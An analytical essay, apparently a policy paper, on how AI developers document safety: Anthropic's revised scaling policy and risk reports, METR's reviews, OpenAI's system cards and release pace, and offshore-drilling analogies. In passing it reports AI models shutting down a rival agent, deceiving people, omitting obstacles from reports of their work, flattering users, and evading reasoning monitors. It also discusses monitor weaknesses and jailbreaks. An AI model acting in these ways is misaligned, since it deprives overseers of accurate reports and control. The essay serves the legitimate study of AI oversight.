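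Karnofsky adds that rigid commitments can distort risk assessments. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it found a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds without adequate safeguards. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the problem to grow.

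Some of these decisions had become close, as with Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. So it published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

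Karnofsky's third argument is that public commitments motivate staff best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the goal of resisting jailbreaks turned out to be. People took the next security level to mean protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach it within about two years without stopping or severely restricting its other work. Staff could then either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

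Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is for its internal testers to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Another is to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of its goals by launching several unusually ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The first of these was undemanding because it only required launching the projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

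These goals mostly concern the company as a whole, so they cannot replace information about the measures on a particular model, which the risk reports are meant to provide. Karnofsky noticed that after Anthropic published its first report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to change the filters were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He hopes the new reports will discourage careless changes in the same way without prohibiting useful ones.

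### The separate argument about competitors

Anthropic also changed the policy because it no longer wanted to promise to stop while others continued. In the new text, it argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a company can neither show that the risk from its models is low nor persuade the public that it is high. A company that stopped during that period might appear to be raising a false alarm.

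Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic may also choose to pause in other circumstances.

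Critics regard the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic now stands for. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

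This dispute hardly affects how much a framework should specify. A company could publish exact measures for every model while refusing to pause alone, or promise to pause without specifying the measures. Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments depends heavily on the commitment to pause, because the pressure he describes came from the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic could have relieved much of that pressure by dropping the commitment and keeping detailed standards. His other two arguments, about prediction and achievable goals, are better reasons for leaving out the detail.

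### The case for fixing measures in advance

Stelling and colleagues, the risk-management researchers whose median score for the twelve frameworks was 18 per cent, make the most systematic criticism of flexible policies. By the standards of the older industries they drew on, a company should decide how much risk it will accept, and how it will manage that risk, before it faces pressure to proceed. By that measure, Anthropic's new policy has a serious weakness. Its plan for misaligned AI systems, for example, is to describe their abilities, tendencies, monitoring and level of risk in the reports. Describing monitoring after the fact gives outsiders no minimum standard to hold the company to.

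The researchers published their scores before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and because they graded only the text of the frameworks, their method could miss the main benefit Anthropic claims for the new system. A framework that only requires a risk report could score badly even if the reports were excellent, and a precise promise would score well even if the company later found that it had chosen the wrong measure. Karnofsky accepts the risk that Anthropic will write poor reports or set goals that aren't worthwhile, since nothing in the policy prevents this. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and press for better ones.

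The history of ASL-3 partly supports both sides. Anthropic promised a fairly specific result before any of its models needed it, and Karnofsky himself says the promise led to protection that would not otherwise have existed. That is hard to reconcile with a general objection to advance commitments. But in October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to specify what the safeguards had to achieve without committing to one fixed list of filters, so that it could change the technical details as it learned more. The commitment seems to have worked because the result was clear, someone was responsible for it, and the company could achieve it in time.

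A new policy could have kept such standards for the next year or so and left only the more distant levels open. Version 3.4 partly does this for chemical and biological weapons by treating the ASL-3 safeguards as a minimum. For models that could help well-resourced teams develop new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, across a wider range of uses. It could have set a similar minimum for internal monitoring, perhaps the share of planted sabotage attempts that monitors must catch. Anthropic would have had to revise it as models changed, but a periodic report would be a natural place to explain the revision.

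Where legal requirements such as those of SB 53 differ from the policy's scope, Anthropic's policy is to meet them through separate compliance documents. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker framework for legal compliance, and that framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. As at OpenAI, the more detailed promises are in the document that is harder to enforce.

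### What outsiders could check in the August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, 30 days after the date it covered. Anyone could verify that it had met its deadline and compare its ratings with those in the first report, from February. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In one experiment, several copies of Claude competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

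The report also disclosed failures that outsiders could hardly have found. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, for eleven months, and that it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had made its most specific promises and done its most admired work in this area. Regular tests of the filters on the products people use might have revealed the gap, but a list of filters for each model would not have if the people writing it believed the filters were working.

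Some of the other disclosures concerned the company's practices more than any one released model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained on misaligned behaviour. A launch-day system card could have covered the training run, but the agents might not have belonged in any model's card. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports but came to think they reveal a good deal of new information.

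Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

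That kind of partial agreement was possible because Anthropic had divided the section's argument into eight numbered claims, so a reader could accept the first and doubt the rest. The first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others dealt with hidden misalignment and with the chance that monitoring and other controls would prevent a catastrophe. The reviewers thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

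The reviewers' finding about monitoring matters most for the question of detail. The internal version included examples withheld from the public, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report had an appendix of several pages on how Anthropic monitors internal use, including evaluations of the monitors and a section on their limitations. A member of the public could therefore read a detailed description of the measure and still overestimate how well it worked. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, because publishing them could help someone evade the monitors. More headings in a framework or model report would not have solved this problem, but a reviewer with access to the internal version could at least tell the public about it.

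The reviewers relied on a document that Anthropic had written, so they could judge its reasoning but had little means of finding incidents it left out. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed. Still, these terms were more restrictive than those Anthropic's policy sets for a full external review, in which reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish freely. The policy requires a full review only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request one.

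METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff used extensive internal data and a private version of the report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

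Under version 3.4, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, so that further acceleration seems likely. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the models had crossed the threshold. The estimate is too uncertain to establish whether they had. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's wording only a week before the date the report covers, to clarify that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

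Under the old policy, a company that reached this conclusion might have had to stop work. Now it may have to arrange a full external review and explain its precautions. Karnofsky predicted that milder consequences would make honest assessments easier, but one disputed case is not enough to test that. The dispute does show that Anthropic still needs clear thresholds after removing its list of required safeguards, because it must decide whether a model is highly capable to know whether a full review is required.

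Reviews of this kind can also lead to corrections after publication, both in periodic reports and in reports on one model. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR updated its review to cover them. Likewise, METR (2026) first reviewed the 11 February version of the report on Opus 4.6 alone, and Anthropic had sent a revised version by 3 March.

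Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit such reports in the ordinary sense, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good alignment score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. On this view, a separate report for each model would give auditors more documents but no better way to judge them, and requiring companies to publish more of the underlying evidence would help more, regardless of the number of reports.

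The long interval can leave readers with outdated information. METR's first review of the August report appeared 97 days after the date it covered, and the second 113 days after. In between, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, whose system card estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by at least 1.5 times. Readers who wanted current information about Anthropic's models already had to combine the risk report with newer system cards, which METR's reviews of the July models did not cover.

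## Fast releases: late, missing and reused safety reports

Anthropic released a new model while METR was still reviewing Anthropic's report on the old ones. A company that writes a report for every model can have a similar problem, because staff may have to rush one report to start the next. How serious this is depends on how often the company releases models and how much of each report is new work. OpenAI publishes dated records of its releases and safety documents, so its models from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6.2 (November 2026) give a fair idea of the burden.

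### How often OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists additions to the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It shows 24 new models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and July 2026, an average of two a month. This counts every separately named version but leaves out image, voice and video models. OpenAI launched the 24 models on 13 dates, often several at once.

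| | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Launch dates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI sped up its releases in the autumn, with seven models in about eleven weeks, not counting specialised versions for fields such as cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed within three weeks. OpenAI then upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian edition of its release notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in mid-November.

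These counts also leave out changes to models that kept their names. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates on 10 February, 16 March and 28 May to ChatGPT's "Instant" models, which answer without long reasoning. Also on 10 February, OpenAI gave models in the API a hosted shell, which lets them run commands on a computer, and allowed the computers they use to connect to networks. Norrland's decision to let Fjord 3 order DNA was a more dangerous change of this kind.

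Old models also stay in use after their successors arrive. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept them in the API at that time, so other companies could still build products with them. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after four months. A framework with an annex for every deployed model would have to cover all the models still in the API, and OpenAI would have to amend it at least once a month.

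### Full cards, addenda and appendices

OpenAI does not write a full system card for every release or update. The table covers thirteen releases and updates. Each date is the day OpenAI made the model available, except for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2, for which the table gives the date of the safety document.

| Date | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 family | Full card |
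| 3 Oct 2025 | Update to GPT-5 Instant | Addendum, published 27 October |
| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Addendum to GPT-5's card |
| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Full card |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update to GPT-5's card; no separate card for GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Full card |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Full card for GPT-5.4 Thinking; none for GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 24 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Full card |
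| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | One full card, after a preview card in June |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Full card |
| 22 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to Astra's card |
| 26 Oct 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to Astra's card |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | One full card |

Eight of the thirteen had a full card, and the other five had a shorter addendum to an earlier card. Even a full card may not cover every model equally. OpenAI's GPT-5 card focuses on two models and puts the test results for the rest of the family in an appendix.

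The short documents save work by referring to earlier ones. OpenAI described the safety measures for GPT-5.1 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Someone who wanted to know what protected GPT-5.2 therefore had to read three documents and work out which measures differed.

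Safety information for GPT-6 Luna is spread across more documents. The first was an appendix to Astra's card, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a joint October update on Sol and Luna and an addendum for a change to Luna on 29 October. A specialist could follow these public documents, but a single current page for each model would be much easier to check and would probably take OpenAI little extra work, since the material already exists.

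The models used for comparison also change. In Astra's card, OpenAI warned that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. GPT-5.6 Sol in the September card may therefore differ slightly from GPT-5.6 Sol in its own July card. If the score changes between the two cards, an outsider can't be sure whether the model or the test changed.

OpenAI does keep a dated log of changes to Astra's card. On 22 September, for example, it corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had run the original test with the wrong settings. With a log, outsiders can see what changed without comparing two copies. Zhu found that comparing copies was often the only way to track changes to frameworks.

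### What OpenAI retested for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long programming tasks. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and deployed it with "the corresponding suite of safeguards we use for GPT-5". The card shows which parts of the safety case OpenAI checked again and which it carried over.

| Risk | Tested on the new model | Carried over |
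|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Five tests of knowledge and laboratory skills | GPT-5's safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Three tests, one of them on simulated networks | Safeguards from GPT-5-Codex, with expanded monitoring |
| Writing malware | Refusals on cases written by policy experts | Policy and training approach from codex-1, an earlier coding model |
| Malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages | Attacks designed for Codex | Default limits on network and file access |
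| Deleting a user's work | A new test, after new training | – |

For malware, OpenAI reused an old measure but produced new evidence that it worked. Codex-1 had refused 98 per cent of the malware requests in the test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused all of them. This kind of reuse takes little work and is easy to defend, because a reader can see that the measure still works on the new model.

The evidence for the biological safeguards was less direct. The five tests measured what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do, which helps to decide whether it needs safeguards but doesn't show that GPT-5's safeguards will work on it. The model can work through millions of tokens in a single task by condensing its earlier work. If a dangerous project were spread across such a task, the text a filter had to check might be quite different from a question in a short chat. OpenAI may have had good reasons to expect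 the safeguards to hold, but it referred to GPT-5 instead of explaining them.

The model also refused every question in one of the five biology tests, so the result reflected its willingness to answer and gave little evidence of its knowledge. It scored 77 per cent on another test, which covered practical know-how that is hard to find in print. A group of experts scored 80 per cent, and the model would have scored higher than them if refusals had counted as successes. A company that runs an old test on each new model still needs someone to check that the test measures the same thing as before.

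OpenAI changed its cyber tests even faster than its models. It introduced the simulated networks in April 2025, replaced many of its hacking puzzles in July, and expanded the networks from two scenarios to five in August. In November it settled on three tests, each linked to a skill past attackers had needed, and by then the April results would have been a poor guide. OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the most cyber-capable model it had deployed, so under the EU Code it probably could not have reused an earlier cyber assessment by claiming the model was "similarly safe or safer". It also predicted that its models would soon reach the High threshold, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High eleven weeks later.

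Some of the other work looks unnecessary. OpenAI ran its usual tests of harmful chat on the model, partly for consistency with its other cards, although it said it did not believe these tests reflected the real risks of a coding model and it had no plans to put the model in a general chat product. A rule that let OpenAI skip those tests and required it to test the biological filters on long coding tasks instead would probably have produced a more useful report for a similar amount of work.

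### Pro models without their own cards

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing to give better answers. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card. The card OpenAI published on launch day covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The post argued that the Pro version was therefore likely the best available system for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research.

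They had noticed the problem by accident. While testing another company's model, they ran a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost $6,000 in computing, and saw that Pro did considerably better. Pro had no card of its own either. Their rough guess was that, for about two months, it had been the strongest model on some biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses.

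Mahajan and the co-author later corrected the post to say that Pro is probably the same model with extra software that makes several attempts at a question and combines them or picks the best. In June 2025, OpenAI had referred users of o3-pro to o3's system card, giving the reason that the underlying model was the same. One reader of the post thought OpenAI also reasoned that an attacker can run the ordinary model many times and choose the best answer, so the safety tests on that model should already allow for this.

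That argument is reasonable if the tests do allow for it. But outsiders can't see the model's full reasoning through the API, so their own version may be worse than OpenAI's. If the ordinary model is only just below a capability threshold, the extra computing might push the system over it. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated most results for the ordinary reasoning model as good evidence about the Pro version, but it ran the biology tests on the Pro version too, because the model was near the High threshold and more computing could raise its scores.

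GPT-5's card was therefore a clear case of a reused assessment. It included a reason for relying on the old results and an exception where they were least reliable. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had asked for something similar when o3-pro came out. He argued that if the company had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it should say so. Adding such a paragraph to each card would take almost no work.

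The post did not claim that GPT-5.4 Pro was dangerous. It said a catastrophe was very unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters also protect the Pro version. Its greater concern was that researchers who rely on published tests would underestimate what the best systems can do.

### Changes too small for a new name

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users. GPT-4o kept its name, so a rule that required a report only for each new model would not have covered the update, even though it changed how the model responded to users.

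In a less well-known case in June, OpenAI deployed a new version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers. Such a change sounds harmless, and OpenAI would have had little reason to write a safety report about it. But automated monitoring detected more content that might break OpenAI's rules, so the company restored the old version less than a week after the update.

OpenAI still presents many of its small updates as changes of style. It said the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant made answers more measured in tone, and the March update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced phrases that tease the reader with more to come. These descriptions are probably accurate, but the o4-mini case shows that developers can't always predict the side effects of such a change. A short set of automatic tests for every update, with a written report only if the results change, would suit these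 cases better than a full card.

Safety reports sometimes come out after the release. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It published the test results 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the work, and OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 per cent. The delay probably did little harm because the update was an improvement, but if it had made the responses worse, users would have gone more than three weeks without the results. OpenAI afterwards added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before each release, which improved its later reports.

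Developers can also change settings by mistake. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on two of its settings and unintentionally did the same to a third, Extended. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. Less thinking probably made the model slightly less capable, so there was no obvious danger. An accidental increase would have been more worrying, because it could have made the system more capable than the one OpenAI had tested.

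A model can also reach many more people without changing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers through its API in April 2025. In May it offered the model to paying ChatGPT users and gave GPT-4.1 mini to all users. Zvi Mowshowitz praised GPT-4.1 but criticised OpenAI for doing too little safety testing. A safety report written for a release to developers might include little about how the model behaves with teenagers or people in distress, and a rule that required a new report only when the model changed would not require one for the wider release.

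### When a point release crosses a threshold

GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Although its name suggests a modest improvement, it was OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to passages of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra had.

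Some safety results got worse. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found both models easier to jailbreak and adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. On most other alignment tests, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

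OpenAI tested the models and wrote a full card, which was the right decision. If it had carried over the September assessment, it would have missed the new threshold and had no reason to change the refusals. But it could only know how much had changed after running the tests. When a new model turns out to be similar to the last one, a company can save time on the writing, and perhaps on outside evaluation, but it can't safely skip the tests that would show whether the models are similar.

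The card also gave the two models different ratings. GPT-6.2 Sol met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity but not the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol, the cheaper model, came within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. A company that assumed its cheaper models were always safer would have been wrong about Sol's cyber abilities, while one that gave the whole family Astra's rating would have overstated Sol's ability to speed up AI research. A joint report can avoid both errors if it rates each model separately.

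### Testing time, cost and automation

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its defences. That day it gave a limited group access to the model and published a preliminary system card. It promised an updated card for the general release, which followed 13 days later. This let outsiders read the preliminary card before most customers got the model, and gave OpenAI time to add to the card.

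"Multiple weeks" is too vague to show how many people did the testing or how much it delayed the launch, since some of it may have run alongside other work. The added computing for misalignment monitoring, which OpenAI put at about 20 per cent, is for running a safeguard, not writing a report. None of these figures shows how much staff time or money a system card requires, so we can't tell from them whether a card for every model would be too expensive.

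The first report probably costs much more than later ones because the developer can reuse the tests. To set a human benchmark for one of the biology tests in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's card, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer 108 questions about laboratory protocols. For another test, experts transcribed procedures they had used and wrote three questions about each of 52 protocols. Twelve other experts then attempted the questions. OpenAI doesn't have to pay for this work again each time it tests a new model. It mainly needs computing power and people to interpret the results, at least until models score too high for the test to be useful.

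Outsiders face similar costs on a smaller scale. Mahajan and the co-author proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation could run a standard set of tests on every major model that lacked a substantial system card, and publish the results. They expected the cost of computing to be the main obstacle, as their own $6,000 mistake suggests. That bill was unusually high because Pro models are expensive to run, but it covered only one set of questions. An outside team also can't inspect the company's filters or internal monitoring, so its report would cover only part of what a system card should.

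OpenAI relies increasingly on automated tests to keep up with its fast releases. For Astra, it used other AI models to generate jailbreaks. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, which made it less likely that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI also retried old jailbreaks to check that they still failed. It can run this kind of test on every version of a model, including small updates that would never get a card.

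Another method replays real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take past conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They check how often these replies break the rules. Ordinary tests often use unusual or artificial requests, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Using real conversations reduces both problems.

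OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, leaving about 470 violations per million before other safeguards act. By September, OpenAI was also replaying its employees' work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

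The method works best for common problems. A sample of ordinary conversations may include no one trying to build a biological weapon, yet a single failure in such a case could matter more than several hundred cases of harassment. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new tool. If Norrland replayed its March conversations before connecting Fjord 3 to the DNA-ordering service, it would find no dangerous orders, because customers couldn't place orders in March.

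## Deepwater Horizon and Nimrod: a generic plan and a system-specific one that both failed

To find out what safeguards GPT-5.2 had, a reader had to go back through the documents for two earlier models. American regulators relied on earlier documents in a similar way when they approved the oil well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, and BP had a single plan for responding to a spill anywhere in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster is a strong argument for documents specific to each system, but people can also trust such documents too much. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, missed the key dangers, and a Nimrod crashed in 2006, eighteen months after the safety case was completed.

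### BP's plan for the whole Gulf

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010 while its crew was temporarily closing an exploratory well called Macondo, in almost 5,000 feet of water. Eleven people died. BP, which was leasing the rig from Transocean, still could not stop the oil leak when Congress held a hearing eight weeks later.

BP's spill response plan, dated 30 June 2009, listed walruses, seals, sea lions and sea otters among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although walruses live in the Arctic. The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility complained in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the plan had no information on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. The federal government had approved the plan anyway.

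The other large oil companies had almost the same plan. The House energy committee obtained the plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, and its chairman described them in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010). Each was at least 500 pages long. One contractor, the Response Group, had written all five and called them "cookie cutter" plans. Four discussed how to protect walruses. If BP could not control the source of a spill, its plan was to assemble a team of technical experts, and ExxonMobil's plan contained the same sentence with a different company name. According to a statement from Senator Markey's office, the five plans had covers of different colours but were 90 per cent identical inside.

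Some of this repetition was reasonable. The companies relied on the same contractor for equipment and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant stored in Mississippi, so accurate plans would also have looked alike. But the references to walruses suggest that nobody at four companies, or at the regulator, had carefully checked the text against conditions in the Gulf.

In their plans, the companies also gave specific figures for the spills they could handle: 250,000 barrels a day for BP, more than 200,000 each for Chevron and Shell, and more than 150,000 for ExxonMobil. As Waxman pointed out, all of these were far above the rate at which oil was then leaking from BP's well, and BP was failing to cope with that leak, so the concrete commitment in its plan was wrong.

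### How the regulator reviewed Macondo

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had assessed the environmental risks in stages. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality retraced these stages in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010). The report showed that little of the work concerned Macondo itself, though the council did not judge whether each analysis was good enough.

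In April 2007 MMS completed two long environmental studies, one of the national leasing programme and one of eleven planned lease sales in the Gulf. That October it wrote a shorter assessment of the sale that included BP's site, which found no significant new effects and incorporated much of the earlier study by reference. When BP submitted its plan for the Macondo well in 2009, MMS applied a categorical exclusion, a rule that lets an agency skip a new environmental assessment for activities that normally do no significant harm. The exclusions it used dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The one for exploration plans did not apply to "relatively untested deepwater", but MMS evidently did not put Macondo in that class.

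The reviewers checked the well's effects on things like shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They did not analyse a spill at the site, because the 2007 studies had already covered spills. But those studies considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels, while BP's worst case for this site was 162,000 barrels a day.

Another part of the agency compared BP's figure of 162,000 barrels with the capacity claimed in BP's response plan, which BP's application gave as 300,000 barrels a day, almost twice the worst case. (BP submitted the application before the June 2009 edition of the plan, which may explain why Waxman's figure was lower.) MMS therefore checked an estimate for this particular site, but the check was only as reliable as BP's general claim about its capacity. The environmental documents mentioned neither number.

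MMS also lost track of its staff's earlier advice. In 2000, staff had warned that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days. They recommended more research on the consequences and proposed to evaluate measures for preventing and containing spills. None of these measures appeared in the 2007 studies, the lease conditions or the review of BP's plan. CEQ did not object to reusing earlier assessments to avoid repetition, but it wanted the agency to keep track of every measure on which an earlier conclusion depended and to carry out a site-specific review in most cases.

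MMS also had little time to review plans. The law gave it no more than 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and it approved some later changes much faster. On 15 March 2010, it approved a permit for a bypass (a new section of the well drilled around an obstacle) on the day BP applied. On 15 April, five days before the explosion, it approved a revised version, again on the day BP applied.

A regulator that reviewed each well separately, though, could have found every one acceptable without noticing that a large spill somewhere was likely. The larger of the Gulf studies called big spills "low-probability events", which was a fair description of the risk from any one well. But it also estimated a 69 to 86 per cent chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more over 40 years of drilling in the central Gulf. This is a reason to keep a document that covers a developer's models as a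 group, like Anthropic's periodic risk report, alongside the documents for each model.

### The well-specific estimate

Two months after the explosion, the agency that replaced MMS issued BOEM's *NTL No. 2010-N06* (2010), a notice to every company drilling in federal waters. Regulations already required a blowout scenario and a worst-case estimate with each drilling plan, but notices issued in 2003 and 2008 had limited how much of this information companies in the Gulf had to submit. The new notice removed the limits. A company now had to provide:

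- an estimate of how fast oil would flow in a blowout, for how long, and how much would escape in total
- the chances that the well would block itself or that crews could stop it from the surface
- the time needed to hire another rig, move it to the site and drill a relief well
- the assumptions and calculations behind the worst-case figure
- the measures it proposed for preventing a blowout and for intervening early if one occurred

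The notice let companies group or reuse assessments. If a plan covered several wells, the scenario had to describe only the well likely to release the most oil. A company could also base its estimate on similar reservoirs elsewhere, if it named them and explained why it had chosen them. Both methods still produce a figure that an engineer can check against the actual site.

The paperwork was modest, at an average of 19.25 hours for each company that responded, by BOEM's estimate, which presumably left out the cost of the safety measures themselves. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, said in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Issues Directive Strengthening Blowout Prevention Requirements* that applicants should already have such basic information and that providing it should not delay permits in shallow water. BOEM's *NTL No. 2015-N01* (2015) replaced this notice but still required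 the scenario and the estimate. BOEM's regional offices are responsible for verifying the worst-case figures, according to its *Worst Case Discharge Determination*.

An equivalent for Fjord 3 might have Norrland state how many people could get dangerous answers if the filter failed, how long the company would take to notice, and how quickly it could withdraw the model. Norrland could give one answer for all the models behind the same filter, provided it based that answer on the most dangerous one.

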